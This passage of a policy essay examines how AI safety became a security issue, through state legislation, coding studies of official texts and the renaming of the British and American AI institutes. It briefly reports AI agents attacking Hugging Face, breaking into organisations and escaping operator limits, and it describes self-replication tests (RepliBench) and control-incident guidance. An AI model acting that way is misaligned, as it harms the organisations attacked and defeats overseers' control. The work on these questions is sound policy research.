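The claim about irreversibility is too strong. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition until 1996 and lifted most export restrictions on it in 2000. It has since relaxed some of its chip controls. The first and last reasons are more persuasive, since an outside scientist can't criticise a test whose results are classified.

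### Whether national security lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that developers and AI safety organisations have used the supposed race with China, and speculation about extinction, to replace established engineering standards with weaker ones.

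Their central question is how safe is safe enough. Engineers answer it with a risk threshold, a level of danger above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop this approach for nuclear power. He proposed that a power station should expose people to no more risk than they already accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technologists should measure the risk and a democratic society should decide how much to tolerate.

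Engineers then have to show that a system meets the threshold. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows one failure in ten. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its target in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the same term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large or how likely. They also criticise the general capability tests used by the Pentagon and by Britain's AI Security Institute. They think military AI systems need to be certified individually for particular conditions, as aviation regulators certify aircraft.

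The paper offers history and conceptual analysis, with no new measurements. Its most serious example is Gaza. It cites press reports that Israeli forces there used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, which such models handle poorly. The forces also reportedly estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, which miss children without phones and people whose batteries have run out. These reports are good evidence that armies use poorly tested systems when lives depend on them, but weaker evidence that a race with China is to blame, since Israel was not fighting China.

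Starr's career also complicates the argument, because he developed demanding safety standards during the Cold War. A severe national security threat therefore does not have to lower standards. But his were for civilian power stations, which answered to public regulators. At Hanford in Washington state, where the government secretly made plutonium for weapons, plants released radioactive iodine over nearby communities in the 1940s and 1950s. Residents learned the extent of the releases only in 1986, when the government published the records. The contrast suggests that secrecy harms safety more than rivalry does.

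Khlaaf and Myers West argue for stricter testing on national security grounds, warning that unreliable AI would leave American forces and infrastructure more vulnerable to China. Their case is therefore a better objection to letting developers choose their own standards than to security claims in general.

### People who cannot make a security claim

*The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma and the Absence of Gender* (Hansen, 2000) describes two ways that a policy of helping only those who can present themselves as threatened neglects other people. The first is "security as silence", where people cannot speak about their insecurity or would be in more danger if they did. Hansen's main example is women in Pakistan at risk of so-called honour killings. The second is "subsuming security", where a woman's danger may be tied to her religion or nationality as well as her sex. The danger then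 does not belong to a distinct group that could serve as a referent object, and others treat it as a private misfortune.

Bertrand later distinguished people who cannot speak, people whose audience rejects what they say, and people whose words listeners do not recognise as a security claim. All three problems arise with AI. Workers who label training data often sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs if they complain. A government without an AI laboratory can object to American chip rules, but the US government has little need to listen.

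Minorities more often face the third problem. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Nobody's survival was at stake, so his case made a poor security claim. He still got a remedy through ordinary politics. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match. The EU's AI Act also restricts such systems without requiring those affected to prove an existential threat.

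But ordinary politics also leaves some people unheard. Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor petitioned their parliament in 2023, but they have no vote in the country where OpenAI is based. States without AI laboratories have an equal voice in the United Nations General Assembly, but the resolution on safe AI that it adopted without a vote in 2024 is not binding. Hansen's argument shows that protection should not depend on making a security claim, but keeping AI in ordinary politics does not by itself give these workers or states any power.

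### What state legislatures have managed

American states have already regulated dangerous AI through ordinary legislation. California's first major attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047.

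Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and they must not punish employees who raise concerns. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Elected legislators therefore decided how much harm counts as catastrophic. This partly achieves what Khlaaf and Myers West want, but the legislators did not say what probability of such harm is acceptable.

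Illinois took the same legislative route with SB 315 in 2026. California's SB 813 is an example of political bargaining. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and developers who obtained a certificate would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage. Supporters of ordinary politics can point out that a company gets something in return for accepting scrutiny, and that everyone can see the terms and oppose them.

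These efforts are good evidence that legislators can address severe AI risks without an emergency, though they give less reason to expect strong laws. California passed its law after legislators dropped the shutdown requirement and the outside audits, the provisions that would have constrained developers most. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

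### Whether ordinary politics is fast and strong enough

Those who want governments to treat AI as an emergency reply that it is advancing too fast for ordinary lawmaking. The European Union took more than three years to pass the AI Act. In November 2025, before the duties for high-risk systems had come into force, the Commission proposed to postpone them. SB 53 took only about nine months from introduction to signature. But if AI research sped up tenfold, as Hinton and his co-authors think it could, developers would make as much progress in nine months as they now make in more than seven years.

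Legislators can partly solve this by giving a regulator the necessary powers in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration needed no new law to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and it kept the plane grounded for 20 months. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the European market. Compulsory halts are therefore possible within ordinary politics, and a regulator that already has the power can act as quickly as a government using emergency powers.

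But the Commission's power covers models that a company has put on the market, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company before it releases anything. To interrupt one, a regulator would also need the auditors inside the company and the power over experiments that Hinton and his co-authors propose.

Legislatures also tend to grant strong powers after disasters. Congress created the aviation regulator in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Air travel could survive the delay because no single crash could destroy it. People who fear that humanity could permanently lose control of AI doubt that there would be a chance to legislate afterwards. Ordinary politics can address their concern only if a legislature acts before the first disaster to grant the power to halt development, and California's experience with SB 1047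 suggests that this would be hard.

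## What official and expert texts show about who uses which security language

Arguments about who can make AI safety a security issue tend to rely on a few famous statements, and it is easy to pick ones that suit a particular view. Two pairs of researchers have tried to be more systematic by collecting official and expert texts and counting what is in them. Their results bear on whether people in different official positions describe different dangers, and whether people who use the same word mean the same danger.

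### Themes in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected twenty-five American speech acts from government bodies, expert organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages by theme with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added more after a first round of reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

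"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" was used only 383 times. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only 7 times. This fits the idea that people who talk about risks want different kinds of policy from people who talk about threats.

The clearest contrast is between Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president.

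| Share of all codes in the document | Commission's report | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the institutions. They say defence bodies tend to look for adversaries, while civilian departments treat the same technology as something to manage.

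They also considered whether the choice of language depends on who is president. Most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's. But Trump's December 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI did not fit the pattern well, and they had too few texts to compare the two presidents properly, so they call this evidence inconclusive.

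A president's language can evidently change a good deal within one term. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the second Trump administration's more careful position in 2026 with its July 2025 action plan, which described a race "to achieve global dominance".

### What the percentages measure

There are reasons to doubt that these figures show the effect of holding a particular office. Congress told the commission to study how AI could meet the country's "national security and defense needs", so it could hardly have avoided military subjects. Biden's order mostly instructed civilian agencies. He left military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which he signed in October 2024. Comparing the commission's report with that memorandum would have been a fairer test.

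The "militarization" code also seems to reflect a text's topic, whether or not the writer is making a security claim. The highest figure that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report for it, 43.7 per cent, is for a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan briefings for legislators. That is four times the commission's share, although the service's job is to explain military AI, not to demand emergency measures.

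Mild language can also accompany a strong measure. In the 2023 order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on the training of their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such reporting as ordinary politics. They may be right about the substance, but an analyst looking only at the order's vocabulary would not guess that Biden had relied on a defence power.

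It is unclear which of the commission's reports they coded. They cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019), but its table of contents ends at page 68, so 696 references to China would mean about ten per page. The final report is a more likely source, since it was 750 pages long, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). This matters for the comparison between presidents because the interim report appeared under Trump and the final one under Biden.

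The commission's fifteen members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, as the Times Free Press reported, so it was not purely a government body either. In 2019 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the other commissioners preferred to deal with "narrow" AI systems in the near term rather than focus on artificial general intelligence. In September 2026 he was among the twenty-two researchers who warned that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity. His case does not prove much, because the technology had changed enormously in those seven years. But it shows that one person can speak for the nation on a defence commission and for humanity among scientists, so the setting may explain a person's security language as much as their profession does.

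### Whom the experts describe as endangered

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that most writers of the expert texts presented humanity as the thing in danger. The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety wrote of "humanity", "states" in the plural and "catastrophic" risks, with an urgency that the researchers did not find in domestic government documents.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, was one exception. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote on behalf of the "free world" and cast China as the main rival. Project 2025, a programme compiled by conservative think tanks, took a similar position.

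This finding depends heavily on which experts a researcher chooses. The Center for AI Safety and the International Dialogues exist to warn about catastrophic risks, so their statements are, as expected, about humanity. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) instead divides the field into three groups and compares one text from each: people worried about extinction, accelerationists (who want AI developed as fast as possible), and critical scholars. In a sample drawn equally from these groups, humanity might well have looked much less dominant.

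The coding required difficult judgements too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based and the statements of the International Dialogues as risk-based. But the 2023 sentence contains the word "risk" twice but not "threat", and its signatories named no enemy or emergency measure. The International Dialogues proposed red lines and authorities to handle AI emergencies, so another careful reader could reverse the two labels. Researchers usually guard against this by having a second person code the same texts independently and reporting how often the two agree, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report no such check.

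The choice of categories affects the result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policies separately for "safety & security" and for "national security". A single code for "security" can group a rule about passwords with a warning about China. The paper also notes that commercial language models give different answers depending on the model and the prompt, so automating the coding would not solve the problem.

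A much broader collection of documents supports some of these findings. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examines federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and finds that national security is among the sectors they cover most. But most documents that mention a given sector or risk devote no more than a few sentences to it, so counting mentions tends to exaggerate how much officials have committed to do.

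### The words around "safety" in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined whether governments mean the same thing by the same word. They built networks of words from European Union, United States and Chinese policy texts dating from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of fifteen terms through each set of texts, one term at a time, and linked words that appeared in the same window more often than chance would predict.

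A word's degree centrality is the share of the other words in its network that it is linked to. The published figures imply that each network had fifty words. In the European network, "high-risk" was linked to 18 of the other 49, a degree centrality of 0.367.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected word | "high-risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
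| Degree centrality of "safety" or *anquan* | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Number of times it appears | 154 | 26 | 196 |
| Words most closely associated with it | health, security | robustness, reliability | stability, evaluation |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as an engineering system to improve, and China treats it as infrastructure that has to support social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things.

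Degree centrality alone gives this conclusion little support. "Safety" has the same score in all three networks, equal to 14 links. It ranks first in the Chinese network only because the other words there have fewer links. Guo and Zhang also exempted "safety" from the filter that removed weak links, so some of those 14 links may be weak.

The conclusion rests mainly on the words that appear near "safety". To rank them, Guo and Zhang used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x,y) the share that contain both x and y, then

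score = log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ (−log₂ p(x,y))

A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other. The three results differ in strength.

**European Union.** "Safety" appears in 715 of the 975 windows that contain "health", which gives a high score of 0.517. The AI Act repeatedly refers to "health, safety and fundamental rights", and product law has long paired health with safety. This is good evidence that European legislators fitted AI into an existing way of regulating products.

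In the American texts, "robustness" scores 0.383 and "reliability" 0.342, but each appears in only 15 windows. A single mention produces that many, because each window holds fifteen terms and moves one term at a time. The American result may therefore come from one or two sentences. The score is higher for rare words that happen to fall near "safety". "Harm" ranks only eighth, although it appears in 147 of the 280 windows that contain "safety". Going by those raw counts, American officials connect safety with harm to people, which is fairly close to the European view.

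**China.** "Stability" comes first with 0.242, narrowly ahead of "evaluation" and "rights" (both about 0.23). Guo and Zhang take it to mean social order. In some cases it probably does, because *anquan* often appears near "society" too. But China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also require companies to provide "secure, stable, and continuous services", where "stable" means that the service does not break down. An English version of the measures encourages the use of "safe and reliable chips", which is a separate concern from both. Because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", some of the contrast comes from language rather than policy.

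The choice of documents probably matters more than any of this. The most frequent term in the American network is "automated system", with 209 mentions. The term is typical of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper about algorithms that affect people's jobs, credit and treatment by the police. Guo and Zhang's list of American words includes neither "China" nor "adversary". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who looked for government texts that explicitly discussed security or risk, found hundreds of mentions of a rival. Both pairs included Biden's order, but otherwise they seem to have read rather different documents from the same government.

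It is quite plausible that officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing often have different dangers in mind when they talk about safety, but the stronger claim that this makes coordination practically impossible does not follow. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing on that action did not require a shared definition of safety. Guo and Zhang themselves warn that policy texts record how governance is supposed to work, and that officials may act differently in practice. They also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, which the history of the EU's AI Act contradicts.

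### Language since the incidents of 2026

Both sets of texts end before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and before company executives and scientists began to give deadlines measured in months. The older national security texts were mostly about what China might do with AI. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute in May, also describes a danger from the capabilities of the newest systems, which can find thousands of weaknesses in software that people thought secure. Mahmood calls releases of such models "national security events".

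The article shows that a writer can keep the nation as the referent object while shifting to a more domestic source of danger. A researcher who codes only for references to China would miss that shift. One article can't show a general change. Repeating both studies with texts from 2026 would take fairly little work and would probably be more useful than refining the old results.

### From what speakers claim to what audiences accept

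Neither study measures whether anyone accepted the claims. The security commission's experience shows that outcomes can differ between measures even when the threat and the audience are the same. Its final report asked Congress to raise spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and Congress has approved far less. In 2022, however, Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, which the commission had also wanted to support. Many others had also lobbied for the chip subsidies, so it is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves.

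Surveys provide some useful evidence about what the public would accept. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people judged sets of rules with varying features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The experiment varied the rules but not the person making a security claim, so it does not show whose claims people would accept.

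People who accept that AI is dangerous may also draw a conclusion the speaker did not intend. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) finds, across nine countries, that people who see AI as riskier are more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Respondents may fear that rivals will use the technology first, or they may take "risky" to mean "important". If the first explanation is right, a scientist who convinces the public that AI is dangerous could increase support for an arms race.

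Officials and legislators are usually the people whose acceptance matters most, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that fewer studies have covered political elites than the public or AI experts. Its surveys of local officials, from 2022 and 2023, are a useful start, though these officials don't control chip exports or the training of advanced models.

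A better study would begin with texts that are easier to compare, such as testimony from congressional hearings, where witnesses with different jobs address the same committee on the same day. In July 2023, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Two people could independently code the testimony, without knowing who was speaking, for who the witness says is in danger, who or what causes the danger, and what the witness wants done.

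The next step would be an experiment. Baele and Thomson (2017) recommend this method in *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory* for studying when such claims succeed. Legislative staff and agency officials would read the same facts about an AI system. Researchers would randomly vary whether the warning was attributed to a defence official, a scientist, a company executive or no one, and whether it described a threat to the country or to humanity. A control group would read the facts without any warning.

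Respondents would then say whether they supported particular measures, such as compulsory reporting or a power to stop a training run. Asking only whether they found the warning convincing would not be enough. The control group is essential because some measures might have majority support without any security claim. Researchers could make the answers more meaningful by asking respondents to take the money for a new inspectorate from another programme they valued.

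Finding enough respondents would be difficult. Suppose that 50 per cent support a measure when one speaker recommends it and 60 per cent when another does. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 people for each speaker, or more than 1,500 for all four versions. Congress has only 535 voting members, so researchers would have to rely largely on staff and officials, and could ask each to judge several warnings.

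They would also need to check the results against real decisions, since people often support measures in surveys that they would not vote for. They could choose a measure that had failed to become law, such as the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and follow it through later bills. If it became law, they could use the hearings, the amendments and the governor's statements to help work out whose arguments had prevailed and what else had happened, such as an accident or an election. In China, outsiders could hardly survey the few officials who matter, so they would have to infer acceptance from budgets, orders to companies and changes in which agency is in charge.

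## What renaming the British and American AI safety institutes changed

In 2025 the British and American governments each renamed the body that tests advanced AI for them. Both dropped the word "safety", and the British replaced it with "security". Some people who had warned about AI might count that as a success, since a minister had adopted the language that gets governments to act. Others feared that he was using their warnings to justify work on different dangers. More than a year of budgets, appointments and published work can help show who was right.

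### From a taskforce to a safety institute

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". That November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Leading AI companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute to do this testing. He later said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

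The government wanted the institute to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It asked the institute to study capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Security officials took part from early on. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a deputy national security adviser, and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio.

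### What Kyle said in Munich and in Parliament

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won the July 2024 election, announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence ministers, generals and diplomats. An AI summit in Paris had ended three days earlier. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign its declaration. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing.

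In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that AI posed risks to the British people, their way of life and the country's "sovereignty and stability". The referent object was therefore Britain, and he did not mention humanity. Most of the dangers he described came from hackers and criminals. He said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but towards the end he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that people had to avoid it "at all costs".

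He and his officials were milder elsewhere. In a press release that day, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, they listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, that risks might come "from the models themselves". But he no longer called loss of control catastrophic.

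A minister's speech had therefore included a scientist's warning, which gives some support to the view that scientists can influence security language. But the warning did not lead Kyle to require anything of AI companies, and he told the Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

### Who had to agree

Kyle needed almost nobody's permission to rename the institute. It was part of his own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so he didn't need a new law, and he explained the decision to Parliament afterwards. Kyle (2025) described the new remit and promised further updates in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee. Her committee did not vote on the change.

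Kyle did need other parts of government to cooperate. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and the institute set up a joint team on criminal misuse of AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess scientific capabilities with civilian and military uses. The institute would also draw on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and on the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which ministers had set up the previous year to study AI and cyber defence. These bodies could have given less help than Kyle wanted, so their cooperation is modest evidence that they accepted AI safety as a security issue, although protecting Britain from crime and cyberattack was already their job.

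The AI companies mattered more, because the institute could not test an unreleased model without its developer's consent. They had already promised access at Bletchley, so their later cooperation does not show that the new name persuaded them. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, mainly about using AI in public services. A company whose models the institute tested was therefore also a possible government supplier.

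### Whether the focus was always security

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI and data affect society, thought the work was changing a good deal. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Birtwhistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He accepted that governments must deal with national security, but wanted the institute to look at inequality, jobs and the environment too.

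Hogarth was right that weapons and cyberattacks had been central from the beginning, and the presence of intelligence officials on the taskforce's board supports this. But he left out effects on society, which were also an original subject. Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that began in 2023 with about £400,000 of government money. This was very little compared with the institute's budget, so Birtwhistle had good reason to doubt that anyone would make up for the lost attention.

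The OECD says the renaming broadened the British institute's mandate to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. This seems mistaken, because the institute was already studying both. It did gain a criminal misuse team, and it lost bias as a subject of study.

Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine how armed forces used AI, but warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could make unready systems look safe. She wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry. The British institute's results partly address her concerns. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, The New York Times reported in May 2026. But they pass their findings to companies that decide what to fix, and they can't stop a release.

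Some people who worry about losing control of AI feared that the institute would now study only attackers. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared this in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) to checking the pilot but not the aircraft. The group wanted governments to prepare for systems that malfunction or resist shutdown even when nobody is misusing them.

### What happened to research on loss of control

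The British institute continued to research loss of control after it was renamed. In April 2025, two months later, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself without permission. To do this, the agent would have to obtain money and computing power, copy its own model out of a secure system, and keep the copy running. The best model tested had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This did not show that the model could carry out the whole process or would try to.

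The institute's first grant programme under its new name offered outside researchers up to £200,000 per project for work that included human oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 the institute and outside partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The OECD lists the institute's current subjects as including "deceptive alignment", the possibility that a system would appear to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

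So the Center for AI Policy's fear has not come true. The new name may even have made this research easier to defend, because a minister could present it as national security work when "safety" was out of favour in Washington. But the institute had been studying loss of control since 2023 and might well have continued under the old name.

Some research on society also continued. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. It also studied how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Kyle had ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech in his announcement, but the institute seems to have interpreted this fairly narrowly.

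The British institute's cyber work became much more prominent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The institute was then the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In May ministers cited its latest research on cyberattacks when they agreed to share information with Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Models were rapidly improving at complex attacks by then, so the institute would have had reason to do more of this work even without the new name.

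### Money, staff and access

Renaming the institute did not increase its budget at first. DSIT planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million for those four years was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers were therefore funding the institute from a programme for economic growth rather than a defence budget.

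A large funding increase came only in October 2026. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million for the institute, equal to half the amount the government had planned for the four years, and £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats. By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These events explain the increase much better than the renaming, which had happened 20 months earlier.

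The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ had become its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This may have strengthened its ties to the security services. But in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, rather than closer to those services. DSIT's responsibilities for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved there too, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported.

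Closeness to the prime minister did not guarantee access to American models. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The institute wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The following month Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. To test models before release, the institute therefore also has to persuade American companies and the American government, and Kyle could not commit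 either of them to providing access.

### How the American institute lost the word "safety"

The American AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023, when Joe Biden's administration set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring together interested organisations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

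On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He was accusing others of making a false security claim to control companies, which was close to an attempt at desecuritisation, at least for American AI.

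He still described the centre's work in terms of national security. Its staff would test American models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would look for hidden back doors and foreign influence in systems from rival countries, and would resist foreign regulation of American technology. He did not list loss of control, and officials could use the word "demonstrable" as a reason to ignore it, since by June 2025 no AI system had escaped its developers' control in a way that caused serious harm.

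Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also thought its core mission had continued. But Carvao (2025) thought the government was abandoning its concern for long-term risk and public accountability in favour of speed and competition.

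Both sides have some evidence. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. These are much closer to what Carvao described. But the centre had not stopped testing. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to such tests, and developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards so that the centre's staff could see what a model could do.

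### A second new name and a new kind of incident

The centre then lost much of its standing. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing assessments of models. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that Burns's successor resigned after a few months and that the centre still had no permanent head in November. Transformer also found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the White House's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that year.

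CAISI's regular funding was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan towards CAISI's total. The published system cards for two of the leading companies' models in 2026 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that the British institute was more useful to the developers, but the measure is incomplete because CAISI can also test models in classified settings.

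In September Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change evidently left its remit nearly untouched, since the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one Lutnick published in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

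The subject missing from both lists returned a few weeks later, on 16 October, when CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber defence agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. Actions that a hacker tricks the agent into taking do not count. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cyberattack because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

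This definition separates accidents from attacks, as engineers do when they distinguish safety from security. The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, which include assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, building ways to shut agents down quickly, and notifying the government after an incident. An American intelligence agency was now treating loss of control as a practical problem. The administration had not restored the word "safety" or adopted the case for slowing down, but companies had reported agents escaping their limits, so the risk was now demonstrable even by Lutnick's standard.

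### How the two cases do on the three-step test

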